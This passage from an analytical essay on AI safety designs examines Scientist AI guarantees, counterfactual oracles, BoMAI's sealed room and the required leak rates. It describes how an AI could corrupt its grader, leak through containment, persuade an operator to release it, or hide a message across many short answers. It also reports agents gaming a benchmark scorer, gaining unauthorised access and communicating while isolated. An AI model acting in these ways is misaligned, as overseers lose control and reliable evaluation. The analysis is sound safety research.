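A geometric version of the argument shows how much depends on this. Picture the differences between a predictor's answers and P_n as an arrow in d dimensions, of which m matter for the harm. If the direction of the arrow is random, those m dimensions contain on average a fraction m/d of its squared length. The chance that they contain at least a larger fraction v is at most

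exp(−(d/2) · [v · ln(v/r) + (1 − v) · ln((1 − v)/(1 − r))]), where r = m/d.

With r = 1% and v = 2%, this limit is about 10^−85 for d = 100,000 and 3 × 10^−9 for d = 10,000, but 0.14 for d = 1,000. If a few common causes determine most of a predictor's errors, the effective number of dimensions may be small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument can fail if many predictors with similar loss differ along the same directions as the harmful errors.

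A goal-directed reasoner inside the predictor would be another common cause. The paper argues that the harmful pattern of errors is rare whatever produces it. But a pattern can be rare among all conceivable sets of answers and still be common among neural networks with low loss. The refined theorem includes a correction term for how the starting weights favour some patterns, but gives no estimate of its size. The earlier dispute between Christiano and Cohen about the prior weight of treacherous hypotheses therefore recurs as a question about R_shell.

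The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariance. Since training receives no signal about the effects of deployment, it can favour dangerous predictors only through accidental correlations with things it does respond to, such as gradients. This removes one important cause of a large C_bad, but models with goals about the future could still be simpler or easier for training to find, as Hubinger suggested for episodic training.

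Experiments could refute a small R_shell more easily than confirm it. Researchers could refute it by searching a narrow loss band and finding many dangerous predictors. To be 95% confident that the dangerous share is below 4 per billion, they would need to draw about 750 million predictors at random and find none dangerous. Drawing a fair sample from the most relevant bands is also difficult, because random starting weights almost never give a low loss.

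### Comparison with the mixture bound

The mixture bound limits the total error of a learner that keeps updating. The new theorem limits the chance that training produces a bad predictor, but not the number of errors after deployment.

Suppose that, at the end of training, a deceptive hypothesis has three quarters of the posterior weight and the truth has the rest. On some kinds of question, each assigns probability 1 to a different outcome. A mixture that keeps updating has a log loss of ln 4 = 1.39 nats on the first such question, then drops the deceptive hypothesis. A predictor that matches P_n perfectly but never updates has the same loss every time, for a total of 1,386 nats over 1,000 questions. Users can include newer observations in a question, and the predictor will take them into account, but it won't remember them for the next question. If the deviations affect all questions, the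 predictor answers 1,000 a day and its developers retrain it once a year, people could read 365,000 wrong answers before the next update.

Under the theorem's definition, this predictor counts as dangerous only if P_n itself predicts the harm. In the earlier simulation example, where the truth has a weight of 2^−20, suppose the chance of harm is one in 10,000 without an answer and releasing the answer would really raise it to 30%. If the simulation hypothesis predicts no change, the log-odds of harm rise by only 0.003 under P_n, while the true increase is about 8.4. The guardrail therefore releases the answer, and the theorem's definition doesn't count this as dangerous.

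Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior containing a model of a malicious agent also predicts the harm the agent would do, which makes the guardrail more cautious. They add that the predictor's explanations would reveal such a model. This argument is convincing for a hypothesis that describes a malicious agent accurately, but it doesn't help against one whose forecasts are wrong on exactly the questions the guardrail is used to answer. They state that their theorems don't settle whether P_n identifies the relevant dangers.

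### What the paper proves and what it assumes

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| P_n is consequence-invariant | Theorem |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Theorem, given a finite C_bad |
| C_bad × R_shell is small | Informal argument |
| The predictor approaches P_n on the questions people ask | Assumption |
| Confident answers that P_n doesn't support become rare | Theorem, given the previous assumption |
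| The training process is consequence-invariant | Requirement for developers |
| The guardrail is safe enough when it uses P_n itself | Assumption to check for each harm and each deployment |

The last assumption concerns the whole deployment, but the guardrail checks one answer at a time. Suppose α is 0.01 and each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.009. The guardrail releases all of them. If the increases add up, they total 9, which raises the chance of harm from one in a million to 0.8%.

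For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper has a simpler baseline result. If a_H(Q) is the increase in the log-odds of H from using predictor Q behind the guardrail, and Q_t is the predictor after t training steps, then

lim a_H(Q_t) = a_H(P_n) ≤ A_safe as t grows.

The equality follows if the predictor's answers converge to P_n, and the inequality is the last assumption in the table. This result needs no limit on C_bad or R_shell, but it allows training to pass through dangerous predictors, so it gives no assurance about a predictor that developers deploy after a finite amount of training. The assumed convergence also allows errors on rare questions. If people ask a predictor ten million questions a day and it is wrong on one in a million, it gives ten wrong answers a day, which could be on the most important questions.

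The evidence so far is theoretical, and the July 2026 version of the paper reports no experiments with a trained predictor. In the same month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of the system. Bengio and colleagues suggest, as one experiment, retraining an existing language model on attributed records. They don't intend to build the final predictor this way, because a language model has already learnt to imitate people with goals, which could make the share of dangerous predictors much higher at the start.

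Apart from Heitzig's concern about the choice among self-consistent forecasts, outside criticism has mostly been about whether the plan is practical. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics expect the guarantees to be less solid in practice and the system to arrive too late. Wiblin also doubted Bengio's claim that the system might be more capable than current models, because if that were true, AI companies would be investing in it. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, but training a model at the scale of the leading companies would cost billions.

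### Influence through the next dataset

Consequence-invariance applies to one training run at a time. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add later observations, including the effects of earlier answers, to the dataset for the next run. A predictor's answers can therefore influence its successors' training data, even though no run rewards that influence.

This can happen in the company example if the first predictor trains on records from before anyone published a forecast, and each later one trains on the latest profits without any record of the forecasts. The forecasts then climb from 6 towards the self-consistent value of 10.5. After eight rounds of retraining, the forecast is 10.42, more than 70% above the first, even though each predictor fits its fixed dataset perfectly.

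Recording what each predictor announced would help. The first two forecasts and the profits that followed them, (6, 7.8) and (7.8, 8.88), determine the reaction rule if it is a straight line without noise. The third predictor could then predict the profit that would follow any announcement. But in the bank example, such records wouldn't help if every predictor so far had announced 0.1.

Text written by AI systems is a second route. Suppose a predictor publishes a false claim and ten websites repeat it under their own names. If the next dataset treats the websites as independent sources, each three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false, the odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of about 59,000 (3^10) instead of 3. Separating claims from facts prevents this only if the records reveal the common origin. Text can also affect how later models behave. LawZero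 cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training on text mentioning undesirable behaviours makes models more likely to reproduce them. Attribution is supposed to block this effect by having the model explain such text instead of imitating it.

People can also reintroduce selection between training runs, even if every run is consequence-invariant. Suppose developers maintain 1,000 lines of predictors, in which each new version inherits its predecessor's weights, and one line steers its users towards outcomes that satisfy them. After each deployment, the developers keep that line, drop half of the others because of complaints, and replace the dropped lines with copies of those they kept. The ratio of steering to non-steering lines doubles each time, from 1:999 to about 1:1 after ten generations. Starting each run from new random weights would prevent the weights from being inherited,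 but the developers might still pass on design choices that they selected based on deployment results.

The theorem doesn't account for such changes. If each run had at most a one-in-five-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor, the chance over 100 runs would be at most one in 50,000. But if a dangerous predictor appeared and influenced the next dataset, it would change the next P_n, which is both the training target and the standard for danger in the theorem. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has selected the data to bring about a particular effect, and they don't analyze such attacks.

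An AI system could influence its successors more directly by writing their training code or deciding which records count as facts. In his interview with Wiblin, Bengio asked AI companies not to let untrusted systems design the next generation. The same caution applies to the software that prepares a Scientist AI's data, because a fixed dataset can still contain an earlier system's judgements about what is true.

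## What the guarantees assume about containment

A predictor that trains on a fixed dataset doesn't need to be contained during training, because its answers can't change records that already exist. The other designs learn from events that happen while the system is running, so their guarantees also depend on assumptions about the rooms, computers and people involved.

| Premise | Where it matters | Step that fails without it |
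|---|---|---|
| The walls pass no information during an episode | BoMAI | An action can't affect the outside world in time to change its own episode's rewards |
| Nobody tampers with the computer | BoMAI, random scoring | The stored rewards and outcomes are the real ones, so the data favour the true hypothesis |
| The answer can't influence the grader | Counterfactual oracle, random scoring | The most accurate forecast gets the best score |
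| Separate runs don't communicate | Resets, several oracles | Every episode starts from the same distribution, and one oracle's scored rounds don't depend on another's answers |
| Readers carry nothing harmful out | Every design whose answers people use | Removing the reward for a harmful answer is enough to prevent the harm |

BoMAI's Space Requirements Assumption states that every sufficiently accurate non-benign world-model needs more memory than the true one, μ. This assumption fails if the room has a leak that lets information out and back in to affect the operator's rewards before the episode ends. The true model μ includes the leak, so μ is itself non-benign, and it can't need more memory than itself. Theorem 5 then no longer applies. The theorems on learning still hold, which makes things worse, because an agent that learns μ also learns how to use the leak. The assumption doesn't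 fail in this way if a message gets out but nothing comes back before the rewards are final, though whatever the message starts outside may affect later episodes.

### Whether an answer can influence its grader

Counterfactual scoring hides some answers from people, but a machine still has to receive and grade them. In his comment on Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that this grader is a physical system in the same world as the oracle, so an answer could affect the loss the grader computes. Turner added that making the grader very hard to hack brings back the problems of boxing, because the developers would still be running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

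Dai replied by describing a very simple grader. The computer stores the oracle's answer with minimal processing, something else produces the label independently, and a short program computes the distance between the two. He conceded that the oracle might still find a way to give itself a loss of zero, but he thought the risk was much smaller than with reinforcement learning or with labels that people produce after seeing the answer.

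In this arrangement people may see the question, but the answer must stay in protected storage until the label exists, which can take a long time. If an oracle answers 1,000 questions a day about profits 90 days ahead, and 1% of its answers are erased, about 900 answers are in storage at any moment.

The bank example shows how much the grader's design matters. Suppose the bank stays open with probability 0.9 and the grader uses squared error. The honest forecast of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.09, and a forecast of 0.91 has one of 0.0901. If announcing 0.91 had a chance q of corrupting the grader into recording a loss of zero, the expected recorded loss would be (1 − q) × 0.0901. An oracle that minimises expected recorded loss would then prefer 0.91 if q were above about one in 900.

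The score 2oF − o² has the same best answer when the grader works, but it has no natural upper limit. If a corrupted grader could record a score of one million, a chance of one in ten billion would be enough to make 0.91 the better choice. Developers can avoid this by using a score with a fixed maximum and a grader that can't record anything higher.

Dai's reply is convincing for an oracle that outputs a single short number, since it is hard to see how two digits could corrupt a program that subtracts and squares. It is less convincing for a grader that reads long texts or runs code the system has written. In August 2026 Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had worked together on several attempts to trick a cybersecurity benchmark's automated scorer. Those agents could do far more than output a number, so the case doesn't refute Dai, but it supports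 Turner's view that a capable system may treat its scorer as another object it can act on.

Paul Christiano's reply, that gradient descent doesn't optimise for tampering, holds because each update is calculated from the formula for the distance, which treats the label as a constant. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, strengthens whatever came before a high recorded reward, so it would also strengthen an answer that had corrupted the grader by chance.

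But training that doesn't reward tampering can still produce a system that tampers. Christiano granted that if an oracle hacked the grader to give itself a loss of zero, it would receive no further updates, so training wouldn't correct it. He noted that the same is true of a system that interferes with its training in any other way or copies itself to another machine.

Dai pointed out that a system would first have to break out of its box to change the label instead of the recorded loss. The guarantees therefore require a secure box as well as a secure grader.

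### What the reader takes away

Boxing delays the operator's influence on the world but doesn't remove it. If the agent persuades the operator of something, the operator will still believe it after leaving the room.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played an AI in a box and tried to persuade five people to let him out. Each would receive $10 for refusing. Three of the five let him out. Five games are far too few for a reliable rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%), but they suggest that knowing about the danger isn't always enough to stop people from letting an AI out.

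Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits what the reader can receive. Its designers write a list of permitted answers and leave out anything that might lead people to release the oracle. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, the designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. An answer chosen from a list of 32 carries at most 5 bits. BoMAI could show its operator 20 texts of 100 characters each in one episode, which can carry up to 16,000 bits at 8 bits per character.

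People reward the oracle after they have read its answer and acted on it, so they can grade things that are hard to specify in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of choosing among research projects. People could fund the project the oracle names and another picked at random, then base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice turned out.

The drawback is that the answer can affect the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle announces it. In their example of a question that fails this test, the oracle has to name which of 26 fictional companies will make the highest profit, and being named raises a company's profit by 30%. If the oracle gives no answer, the highest profit is 25. But a company that would have made 20 makes 26 if the oracle names it, so that answer is correct too. The oracle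 can make any of the six companies with profits from 20 to 25 the most profitable by naming it.

The limit on length applies to each answer separately, and two safe answers may be unsafe together. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half comes from a list of 32 harmless messages, but nobody has checked the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs. One pair might form a message that leads people to release both oracles.

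If the grader can't score either half until it has both, each oracle could earn more by supplying its part of that message than by answering honestly. This problem disappears if people can verify each half separately. They check the first oracle's half, reward that oracle and shut it down, then do the same with the second before combining the halves, so neither oracle can gain from the combination.

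A single oracle can do the same over time. One hundred 5-bit answers add up to 500 bits, enough for about 60 characters of text. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle care only about the reward for its next answer. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* likewise warns that restricting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" slows persuasion, but each question gives it another chance to pass on part of a hidden message.

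### How small the leak rate has to be

No real barrier is perfect. Suppose each episode leaks with probability 10^−4, independently of the others. The chance of no leak in 10,000 episodes is

(1 − 10^−4)^10,000 ≈ 0.37,

so a leak is more likely than not. To keep the total risk below 1%, the probability per episode must be about 10^−6 or less.

Longer operation requires a lower leak rate. If the truth has weight 2^−20, the error bound allows the heaviest world-model's forecasts to be wrong by at least 0.1 in up to 2.2 billion episodes. Keeping the total risk below 1% over that many episodes would require a leak rate of about 5 × 10^−12 per episode. BoMAI's main theorems describe the limit of infinitely many episodes. In that limit, a leak is certain if the leak rate is fixed, independent across episodes and above zero. The total risk can stay below 1% forever if the leak rate falls fast enough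 that the rates of all episodes add up to less than 0.01.

If the chance of a leak is 10^−6 per episode, the chance of at least one leak in 10,000 episodes is at most 1%. This holds even if the episodes are not independent, because the chance of at least one leak is never more than the sum of the chances for the separate episodes. But it requires the chance to be 10^−6 in every episode, whatever the system writes.

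Treating leaks as independent events with a fixed rate is optimistic, because an AI system's outputs can change the leak rate. Suppose a room leaks with probability 10^−6 per episode as long as the agent gives ordinary answers. After 5,000 episodes, with a total risk so far of 0.5%, the agent finds a kind of answer that causes a leak one time in 100. If it keeps giving such answers, the risk of a leak over the next 500 episodes is more than 99%, and the 5,000 episodes without a leak would not have predicted this. If a leak also raises the recorded reward, training will make these answers more frequent.

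How long a leak's effects last also matters. If leaks occur at a rate of 10^−4 per episode and each affects only its own episode, 10,000 episodes contain one affected episode on average. If the first leak does lasting damage, for example by altering the grader or leaving a message that later runs can read, it affects every episode from then on, and the expected number of affected episodes rises to about 3,700. Even at a rate of 10^−6, lasting damage raises the expected number from 0.01 to about 50.

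After such a leak, a bound that assumes fresh starts or honest grades no longer covers any later episode, even if nothing else leaks. Only the on-policy mixture bound can still apply, and it requires that the true hypothesis include the effects of the leak.

These premises have failed in practice. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that test environments it had believed to be offline were not. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated.

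Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, or about one in 23,500. As a rough comparison with the arithmetic above, that rate would give about a 35% chance of at least one leak in 10,000 runs if leaks were independent. The six were clearly not independent, because four came from the same evaluation. The count also leaves out any run in which a model reached the internet but didn't break into anything, so the true leak rate may have been higher.

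The rate in ordinary practice was more than 40 times 10^−6. This figure isn't an estimate for the sealed room BoMAI needs, because none of these environments was one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### What a sufficient box would look like

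Cohen and colleagues describe a possible room in an appendix and consider it well within the budget of a nation or a large company. The operator sits in a glass chamber inside several sealed shells, with near-vacuums between them, and can see the screen but can't reach the computer. If sensors detect a breach, the installation erases the computer's memory and blows itself up. Cohen and colleagues consider this risk to the operator much smaller than the risks of coal mining.

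Their argument that the room is secure rests on three physical assumptions:

- Information can travel only by matter waves (such as sound), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
- The operator can't start a nuclear reaction with only their body and clothes.
- The operator can't control their emission of any particles that pass through glass.

From these assumptions they argue that a suitable design can keep the information leaving the room below a chosen number of bits. This is slightly weaker than the premise in the table, which allows none to leave. They also leave part of the engineering open. The chamber needs a solid support, and they offer only a strategy for keeping vibrations from carrying a message through it.

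Other writers on containment expect less from physical barriers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box*, examine and criticise a range of methods for controlling an oracle. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which draws on that work, recommends physical confinement in every case, but not as a sufficient safeguard. It recommends simple barriers over clever ones, since an AI system might hack an advanced electronic lock but can't kick down a wall if it has no limbs.

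*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) calls for containment that holds against a system trying to escape, whereas Cohen and colleagues designed BoMAI's box to give the agent no reason to seek anything outside it. Babcock and colleagues found that every major software isolation product they examined had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. Even with the computer disconnected from the internet, the system could falsify its test results, interfere with the monitoring or modify the hardware it runs on.

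They recommend several barriers of different kinds, so that a flaw in one doesn't open the others, together with tripwires that detect escape attempts. For example, if three barriers each fail independently in one episode out of 100, all three fail together with probability 10^−6, which meets the target above. But if they share a flaw that opens all of them in one episode out of 10,000, the overall rate is back at about 10^−4.

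Babcock and colleagues also worry that researchers will disable a protection that gets in the way of their work. They see containment as a way to test systems while developers look for better safety properties, not as a long-term solution.

### Which premises developers can test

Developers can test walls against the channels they know about, for example by measuring how much sound gets through. Estimating the leak rate by counting leaks takes much longer. To be 95% confident that a constant leak rate is below 10^−6, they would need about three million episodes without a leak and a reliable way to detect leaks. No number of clean episodes can rule out a channel that nobody has thought of, or show how well the walls would contain a more capable system than the one tested. Babcock and colleagues think confidence can come only from time and careful review by many independent experts.

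Tampering with the computer is easier to detect. Developers can keep a second, tamper-proof record of every reward and compare it with the computer's memory. This reveals tampering only afterwards, and only if the second record is safe. Cohen and colleagues also call for a formally verified operating system, meaning one with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. Such a proof still assumes that the hardware works as described.

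Developers can test a grader in a similar way, by sending it deliberately hostile answers and grading the stored answers again on a separate machine. But these tests can't show whether the oracle aims to make the true distance small or only the recorded one. To find that out, developers need a method for examining how the trained system works inside, or an argument like Christiano's about what training tends to produce.

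Developers can check for communication between runs by placing a random number in one run and searching the others for it. This check would reveal accidental leaks, such as a shared file that survives a reset. It would probably miss a deliberate message, which could take a form nobody is searching for.

The premise about readers is the hardest to test, unless the oracle is low-bandwidth. People can consider what would happen if someone acted on each of 32 permitted answers. They can't do this for an oracle that writes freely, because there are about 10^143 possible texts of 100 characters, even with only 26 letters and a space. Developers can then only argue that the oracle has no reason to write something harmful and that its readers would notice if it did.
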